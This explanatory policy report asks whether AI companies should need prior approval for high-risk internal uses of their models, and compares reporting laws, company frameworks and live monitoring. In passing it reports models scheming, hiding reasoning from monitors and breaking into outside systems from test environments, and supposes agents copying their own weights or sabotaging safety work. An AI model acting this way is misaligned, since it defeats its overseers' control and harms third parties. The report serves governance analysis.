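# Prior approval for high-risk uses of AI models inside the companies that build them

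## What happens inside AI companies, and what an approval gate would control

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their newest models internally before they sell them, and some of those models never go on sale. Making a model available only within the organisation that developed it is usually called internal deployment. The practice is not new. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research. Since then, companies have handed more work to their models. In 2026 AI models write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and thousands of copies of a model may work on a single task at once.

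This has raised the question of whether a company should need permission before it starts certain internal uses of its models, much as the police need a warrant before they search a house. An approval gate is a rule that bars a stated use until a named person or body has approved it, or until a stated condition holds. The debate centres on three uses. The first is autonomous AI research. The second is access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy of them can run it. The third is the large agent run, in which many copies of a model use software tools to work through a task over many steps.

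### How internal use differs from public release

AI companies train their public chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around them, and log their inputs and outputs. Employees can work with less restricted models. These may include checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, possibly before any safety training, and helpful-only models, which are trained to comply with requests and lack the public version's refusals. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies accept the risk because the users are staff, the company controls the environment, and an unrestricted model is more useful to researchers. Safeguards also tend to lower performance, as Stix and colleagues point out, which gives companies an incentive to use weaker ones internally.

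Internal models may also have broader permissions than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. They may read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, and staff may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that steer them. In 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what companies allowed, so they could only list conceivable permissions, up to the power for a model to change its own training or the tools that oversee it. Some evidence has come out since, including a case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and an engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster and a little explanatory text. Claude worked through the live jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found the cause in about two hours. That was a good result, but it also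 means a model had working access to the systems that train models.

Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, academics probe it and journalists write about it, whether or not the company wants them to. Internal deployment produces no such public evidence, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Even when Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to judge how far AI speeds up research there, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

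### The scale of internal use in 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high.

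Code counts are a poor measure of who decides what to build. A closer measure is Anthropic's September 2026 figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure depends heavily on what "leads" means, and Anthropic itself classifies the work as led by Claude or by people. OpenAI's account from the same month, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more qualitative. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

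OpenAI has also described one of the largest agent runs that the public knows of. On Tuesday 1 September 2026, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They set an internal model that had just improved sharply to work on all the problems still open. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that by Saturday, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it had a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. Counting back 88 hours from Saturday puts the launch on Tuesday or early Wednesday, so the run must have started within about a day of the rumour. OpenAI told the public about it on 8 September,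 after it had ended, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

### Three uses and how each could do harm

Most company safety policies of the early 2020s centred on tests before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay of January 2025, explains why that is not enough. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because the person at risk is mainly the buyer. A powerful model can harm people who never bought it, even before release. Outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR recommended earlier testing (at the least, before widespread internal use), tighter security, monitoring and more disclosure, but did not call for prior approval. Extending its argument to an approval gate requires judging, for each use, whether harm could be done before anyone reading a report could step in.

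The first problem with automated AI research, the use of AI models to build better AI models, is that it shortens the time between models. A model that speeds up research brings its successor sooner, and the company has every reason to put that successor to work at once, which brings the next model sooner still. In a hypothetical case, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, roughly how little computing power a given level of performance requires, improves threefold a year, and suppose that AI raises this to ninefold. A year's progress at the old pace would then take six months, because nine is three squared. (They call this a tripling of the rate, but it is a doubling. A tripling would mean a 27-fold yearly gain, and the same progress would take four months.) If a company produces a new generation for each old year's worth of progress, a three-month safety review would take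 up half of the cycle instead of a quarter.

Companies can also speed up checking by giving it to AI. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public site. That is useful, but the reviewer would have missed the rest. If the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it share a blind spot, both would miss the same bugs.

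Haste alone would result in badly tested models. Apollo's first threat scenario, loss of control, adds a model that schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model doing AI research could sabotage safety work, alter the monitoring or tamper with the training pipeline. Meanwhile, its good results would lead developers to give it more computing power and autonomy. This scenario is an extrapolation. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen only incompetent scheming in controlled settings, and Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. More recently, however, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people who monitor it.

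Access to weights is dangerous because a copy cannot be recalled. Someone who steals the weights can run them on other hardware without the developer's logs or filters, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The thief could be a foreign state, an employee or the model itself, since an agent with broad enough permissions might copy its own weights to machines the company does not control. METR notes that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping the use, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist, even if nobody runs them. A gate could govern each time someone reads, copies or moves the weights, but stopping thieves who bypass the gate requires security.

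Apollo's second scenario also involves access to a model, this time by authorized insiders. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model and gradually turn it to their own ends, in the extreme case to seizing political power. Corporate abuse ordinarily requires many people and leaves a paper trail, but AI workers could take the place of those people. Outsiders might not notice the build-up in capability, because gains from better software require no new data centres. This scenario has the least direct evidence of the harms in this section, but it matters for the design of a gate because the gate would also have to restrain the company's own leadership.

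Small faults become big ones when a company runs many agents at once. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work in under four days, more than any team of people could read as it happened. The copies also share the same weights, so a fault in one is likely to appear in many. Kwon and Casper add that systems working together can produce behaviour that none of them would show alone, which limits what a company can learn from testing a single copy. OpenAI's agents were proving theorems, which is fairly harmless. The same number of agents with access to live networks would be more dangerous, and Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

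### The warrant as a model

American law has a well-developed system of prior approval for police searches. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the police generally need a warrant from someone neutral, normally a judge, to search a home. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court reasoned that officers competing to catch criminals should not decide for themselves whether the evidence justifies a search. To get a warrant, an officer must swear to the facts and show probable cause, a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe the place and the things sought, so a warrant to look for a stolen car doesn't allow the police to read the owner's letters. Under the federal rules, the warrant expires after at most 14 days, and after the search the officer returns it to the court with an inventory of what was taken. In an emergency,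 the police may search without a warrant and justify the search afterwards.

An approval gate needs much the same parts. The right-hand column below shows them for a gate on large agent runs. The details, including the threshold of 1,000 copies, are only examples.

| Part | In a search warrant | In a gate on large agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A search of a private home | Starting more than 1,000 copies of an unreleased model on one task |
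| Applicant | The police officer, under oath | The head of the team that wants the run |
| Approver | A judge with no stake in the case | A company officer outside that team, or an outside body |
| Standard | Probable cause | Evidence that monitoring would catch misconduct in time to stop it |
| Conditions | The place and items that the warrant describes | The task, tools, files and networks open to the agents |
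| Expiry | 14 days at most | The end of the task or a fixed date, whichever comes first |
| Record | An inventory for the court | Logs of what the agents did, with a report to the approver |

Unlike a warrant, which protects a private person against the state, a gate would protect the public against a private company. A judge mostly weighs facts that already exist, such as what a witness saw, while whoever approves an agent run has to predict the behaviour of a system that may never have run at that scale. Like judges, approvers would usually hear only from the applicant, who knows far more about the case than they do. A judge can sign a warrant within hours, whereas a gate that took a week would have taken longer than OpenAI's entire run.

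### Models that may never go on sale

It has become harder to argue that internal deployment is a passing phase and that every important model will eventually face the tests required for release. In November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People in and around both companies were debating whether to deploy future frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability yet reached) only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

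Mills's sources are anonymous and disagree with one another, and some think the control problem is fixable. But neither company's reply amounts to a denial. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

If companies keep their strongest models internal, those models will never be subject to rules that take effect on release, which are the most developed form of oversight. Companies could still use the models to do research and handle model weights, and could run thousands of copies. The few laws that mention internal use, such as California's, mainly require reports.

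There are four main positions on what to do about that. Under the first, companies could begin any internal use they choose, provided they monitor and report on it. Under the second, the company itself would approve each high-risk use beforehand, through people separate from the team that wants it. Under the third, an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent assessor, would make that decision. The fourth would replace case-by-case judgement with fixed rules, such as a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its first use in AI research.

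## The case for reporting and monitoring without prior approval

A person can think internal use of AI is dangerous and still oppose requiring prior approval for it. On this view, permits are a poor way to reduce the danger, and companies should instead record what their models do, report what goes wrong and pay for any harm. Most current law on internal use takes roughly this approach, as does the White House's agreement with six leading AI companies.

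### Why a permit may be the wrong tool

Prior approval works best when the system it covers stays the same, but internal AI systems keep changing. As Kwon and Casper describe, companies can retrain them on private data, connect them to other systems, and split one system into several variants that develop separately. A model may also go from experiment to everyday tool without a clear moment of deployment. If an approver approved a system in January, staff might be using a quite different one by March. The company could reapply after every change, but a busy research group might then have to apply every day, and approvers would have to either delay the work or approve changes without proper review.

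Research is also hard to describe in advance, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one. When OpenAI set its agents to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, nobody could have known which problem they would solve or what they would need to try. A truthful application to "use 10,000 agents on mathematics" would have given an approver little information about what the agents were going to do, far less than a log of the run would contain.

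To judge an application properly, a reviewer might need to see training methods, test results and plans, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Thieves could target the reviewer, and the reviewer's staff might later join a competitor. People in this field do change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the state office that receives the companies' safety reports. A regulator that receives only summaries holds less secret information that could be stolen or passed on.

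Delay would also help competitors that do not need prior approval. CCIA, a technology trade association, has urged state legislatures not to pass measures that "will propel innovation elsewhere". It was commenting on the California and New York legislation, which requires no outside approval, so it would presumably object more strongly to an approval requirement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, calls a coordinated slowdown "literally impossible" because some company leaders would never agree to one. A general slowdown demands much more than a review of particular uses, but competition would put pressure on both.

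This position relies on tools that work after a use has begun, rather than on a permit. Logs let a company reconstruct what a model did. Incident reports let a government spot patterns across companies, and auditors can check whether a company's account is true. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent harm but lets it choose how, which matters because the company knows its systems better than any regulator does.

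Policy researchers who favour this approach tend to see it as a first step. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while acting too late leaves society exposed. Reporting eases this dilemma because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. Ziosi and colleagues add that California's law should not be treated as final, and that the state will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

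### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed law of this kind. Its internal-use duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

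In its framework, the company must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law sets no standards for any of this, but a company must follow whatever it writes in its framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained. The law therefore does not require an approval gate, but a company that put one in its framework would have a legal duty to respect it.

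New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical, according to Kwon and Casper, and the main differences are who receives the reports and how quickly.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months |
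| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Incidents that put life in imminent danger | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |

The public sees little of this. SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state must publish anonymised totals on incidents each year. New York's incident reports are exempt too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. Amendments removed that duty and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an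 analysis by the California Legislature. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in mid-2026, so the maximum penalty would be about a millionth of its value. Lawsuits by victims could cost a company far more, but only after the harm has happened.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights and most cases of lost control count only if they result in death or injury. If a foreign state stole the weights of a company's best model and no one was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft within 15 days. One category that doesn't require injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

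The offices that receive the reports are still being set up. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law that sends incident reports to its emergency management agency and attorney general, according to KPMG. Reports about the same few companies will therefore be held in different states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

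All this could change if the federal government overrides the states. After two earlier attempts in Congress had failed, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026 that would replace state AI laws (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

### Whether EU law reaches internal use

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think covers a company that deploys its own system internally in the EU. The position is less clear for a model without the tools and software that turn it into a system, because the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market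 if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could dispute whether research on its next model is "essential" to a product that does not exist yet.

Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper read this as covering, for example, a model built to study AI safety, but not one that speeds up commercial development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service. In their view, this covers only work that precedes any deployment, so it does not exempt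 internal deployment. A company might reply that using a model to build its successor is also development.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that whether the Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question". American companies may also do most of their internal work in the United States, in which case the Act would apply only through some European link, such as the use of a system's output in the EU.

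The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet them. For the most powerful models, signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. Extra computing power or access to new tools can trigger a fresh assessment, and companies must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo notes. But a company must submit its detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. Companies define their own risk levels and largely decide when a change is big enough to need a new assessment.

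### Three gaps in the reporting laws

Kwon and Casper examined these laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

The scope of the state laws is unclear because neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. It could depend on the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would never apply to a model used only internally.

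Assessing a changing system at fixed times leaves another gap. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily through February while giving it new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it need not tell anyone until the next quarterly summary. One of the main arguments against approval gates is that internal systems change too fast for a permit to stay valid. Such changes would also make a quarterly report out of date, so the argument supports continuous monitoring much better than it supports the reporting that current law requires.

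Finally, regulators depend on the companies for nearly everything they know. Under the federal bill, an official could demand details of a secret model only after learning that a company covered by the bill had one. New York's registry will identify the companies but not their internal systems. Both states ask for summaries instead of the underlying test data, and neither law includes an independent way to check that the summaries are accurate.

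A legislature could close all of these gaps without an approval gate by defining extensive use, demanding the test data and paying for independent checks. California is moving in this direction, although none of the audit laws it has already passed requires a developer to have an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

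### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently, and a committee of independent board members should make sure the company fixes any problems.

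The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims for its board committee to have met. The pledges remain voluntary and include no date for the auditors to finish their work.

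The accord covers training, so it applies to models that the public never sees. An outside auditor could provide some of the independent checking that the state laws lack. The accord does not require companies to get approval before any internal use. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him praising their "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

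### Logging everything, and watching live

Between quarterly summaries and yearly audits, nobody outside the research team may know what a model is doing for long periods. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Adler (2026) proposes monitoring inside the company to cover these gaps. After reviewing the companies' public documents, Adler worried that the companies left most internal use unmonitored, even when models were writing security code or analysing the results of safety tests.

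Adler wants companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their frontier models, search the logs afterwards for signs of scheming or other misconduct, and follow up on what they find. This would not slow research, since the analysis happens later, and it would cover uses that nobody thought to declare in advance. Its usefulness depends on how soon someone checks the logs. If a company analysed them only once a week, a run as long as OpenAI's 88-hour mathematics run could end before anyone looked at it.

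The stronger version, which Adler thinks will probably be necessary soon, puts every internal use under a real-time control system. Suppose an agent tries to copy a file of model weights to an outside server. The system could hold the command, compare it with the agent's task, and block it or ask a person to decide. Ordinary commands would go straight through. In effect, the agent needs prior approval, usually from software, for each of its riskiest actions, although the company needs no permission to start the run.

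Monitoring avoids much of the difficulty of predicting research, because the monitor judges an actual command instead of a plan. It also relies heavily on the monitor. With thousands of agents, another AI model would have to do most of the monitoring, and it could miss a harmful action made up of many harmless-looking steps. Some insiders already say that the most advanced models sometimes give their monitors false explanations to hide what they are doing. If the agents also write the company's security code, as Adler notes, they may be able to weaken the system meant to contain them.

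### Harm that reporting cannot undo

The main objection to reporting and monitoring without prior approval is that some harm is permanent by the time anyone finds it. Adler compares AI companies to laboratories that test new pathogens, where a leak can reach people who had nothing to do with the work. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that "mere transparency is insufficient".

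The strength of the objection depends on the use. It is strongest for stolen weights, because reporting the theft does not recover them. With automated research, a company can delete a sabotaged model, but only if it notices the sabotage before using that model to build others. With a large agent run, the danger depends mainly on whether the agents can reach live networks.

Supporters of monitoring reasonably reply that an approver cannot reject a use because of a danger nobody has foreseen, and that people often learn which dangers are real from small incidents. They add that live monitoring can stop an action before it does permanent harm, which a permit issued a week earlier cannot, and that better security would do more than any approval requirement to prevent theft of the weights.

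The incidents of 2026 support both sides. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. As supporters of reporting had hoped, these reports gave the public evidence of a risk that had been mostly hypothetical, and the accord now says that companies should prevent their models from accessing systems in unintended ways. But by then the models had already entered systems belonging to people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

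OpenAI's case is harder for supporters of reporting to explain. Basu cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company already had the information that better reporting is supposed to provide. A duty to report the incidents afterwards would not have made the executives act on the warnings. Someone would have needed both the authority to stop the work and a reason to do so.

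## The case for approval by the company itself

Under company approval, someone inside the company but outside the team that wants a high-risk use would have the authority to refuse it. The approver might be a safety officer, a committee or the chief executive. Outsiders might later check how the company decided but would have no say in the decision.

### Why the company may be the best judge

A company's own staff know things about a model that an outsider would need weeks to learn, such as what data it was trained on, how earlier checkpoints misbehaved and which monitors raise false alarms. They can question the engineers and run another test the same afternoon. They also know the company's procedures and controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on these as on the model, for instance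 on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo uses this point to argue for bringing outsiders in, but the same point also favours approvers who already work at the company.

An internal approver can decide quickly. Before OpenAI's hurried run on the Millennium Prize problems, a safety officer in the same building could have read the plan, asked whether the agents could reach the internet, and decided by evening. If the agents had done something alarming on the second day, the officer could have suspended the run. The company could also issue standing approvals, for example for any run of fewer than 500 copies without network access, so that researchers would apply only for unusual runs. This partly meets the objection that internal systems change too fast for permits.

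Approval by the company also keeps secrets safer, because training methods and test results never leave the company. The company can set its computing cluster to block any large job without an approval code, so nobody can forget to apply. An outside regulator can usually only punish an unapproved run after finding out about it.

### What the three frameworks require

The closest thing companies have to an approval rule today is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a company explains which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one and that four more joined later. It counted twelve that had done so. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now cover internal use to some extent,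 but decisions under them apply to models and deployments, not to individual research projects or agent runs.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic publishes the detailed reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes every internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Staff experts write the report and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

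Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

This falls short of a full approval gate because the analysis can come after the use. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally between two reports, it has 30 days after recognising the greater risk to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Eight runs as long as OpenAI's 88-hour one could fit into those 30 days. Outside review also comes late. Anthropic must arrange it if the Trust requests it. It must also do so if the public report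 leaves out important information and either a model could fully replace its research scientists and engineers or automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. The reviewer gets the report at about the same time as the board and has 30 days to comment, so the chief executive will normally have decided already.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model under development reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. This high threshold is the framework's clearest trigger for internal use.

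The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, oversees the framework. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether deployment is safe enough. The leadership can reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

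Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring approval for a whole class of internal use. It sets critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for advanced machine-learning research. A team that wanted such a model to run most of the company's training experiments might argue that the model cannot sabotage them without a monitor noticing, and support this with tests in which other models tried to do so. The reviewers would look for weaknesses in those tests before the deployment went ahead.

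It is less clear who those reviewers are. In April, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section "thin", with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. Google does name Google DeepMind's Launch Review as the forum that approves model releases.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
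|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Does internal use need approval? | Yes for "relevant" decisions, but the full analysis may come later | The most dangerous models need safeguards during development | Large-scale use of certain models needs a safety case review |
| What triggers it | Risk from misalignment or automated research well above that of earlier models | Critical capability, most clearly | A critical capability level in machine-learning research |
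| Who advises | Staff experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Little public detail |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal reviewers |
| Who can overrule | The board and Trust must agree if the case relies on the risk from other companies | The board | Little public detail |
| Does the board hear of it? | Yes, after approval of each Risk Report | Yes, through its Safety and Security Committee | Little public detail |

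A promise that appears only in these voluntary policies may also lack legal force, because the framework that binds a company under SB 53 can be a separate document. For OpenAI, that document is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law differs from its own policy.

### Approval for single acts

Companies already use approval gates for some narrower actions. The best-documented one protects model weights through multi-party authorization, which means that no one can perform a sensitive action alone. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes how the company planned to do this as of October 2024. An employee who needed direct access to the weights would give a reason and confirm the request with a physical security device, and another employee would have to approve it. The system would then grant only the permissions needed for the job, for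 a limited time. Most researchers should never need to apply, because their tools would let them work with a model without touching its weights. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, but many of the security measures were already in place.

A gate like this works well because copying a file is a single, recognisable event, and a colleague can judge the request in minutes. It cannot cover everything, since the servers that run a model have to load its weights all the time. A colleague on the same team may also approve requests out of politeness. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand, because it judged that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the level of risk much. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has since introduced a security level that includes measures against insiders.

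Companies can treat helpful-only models in a similar way. For example, a researcher who wants to test how much a model knows about nerve agents applies with a reason and gets access to the unrestricted version for a fixed period. This process has most of the parts of a search warrant, including an applicant, a stated purpose and an expiry date. The approval is more exact than anything in the three frameworks, but it only controls who may use the model, so a researcher with valid access could still start a dangerous agent run.

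### What companies reported in 2025, and what has changed

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, asked companies how they handled internal deployment. It published answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai, though not every company answered every question. Two said they gave time-limited access to helpful-only models, and only to staff who had applied with a legitimate research need. One said it logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. None chose the options for analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity or for monitoring outputs live.

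The institute also asked what safety testing companies required before broad internal deployment. One had no formal requirements, while another applied the same risk management to internal and external use. OpenAI pointed to its framework, which would require additional safeguards during development for models that had reached the Critical level or were forecast to. Asked separately about timing, OpenAI said outside safety tests had finished after broad internal deployment. Another company had finished them before, and a third had done so only for some risks.

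OpenAI also told the institute that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had any. It seems not to have done so in time. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the next version. An unreleased model had got into external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. OpenAI responded by tightening the permissions and network access of its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

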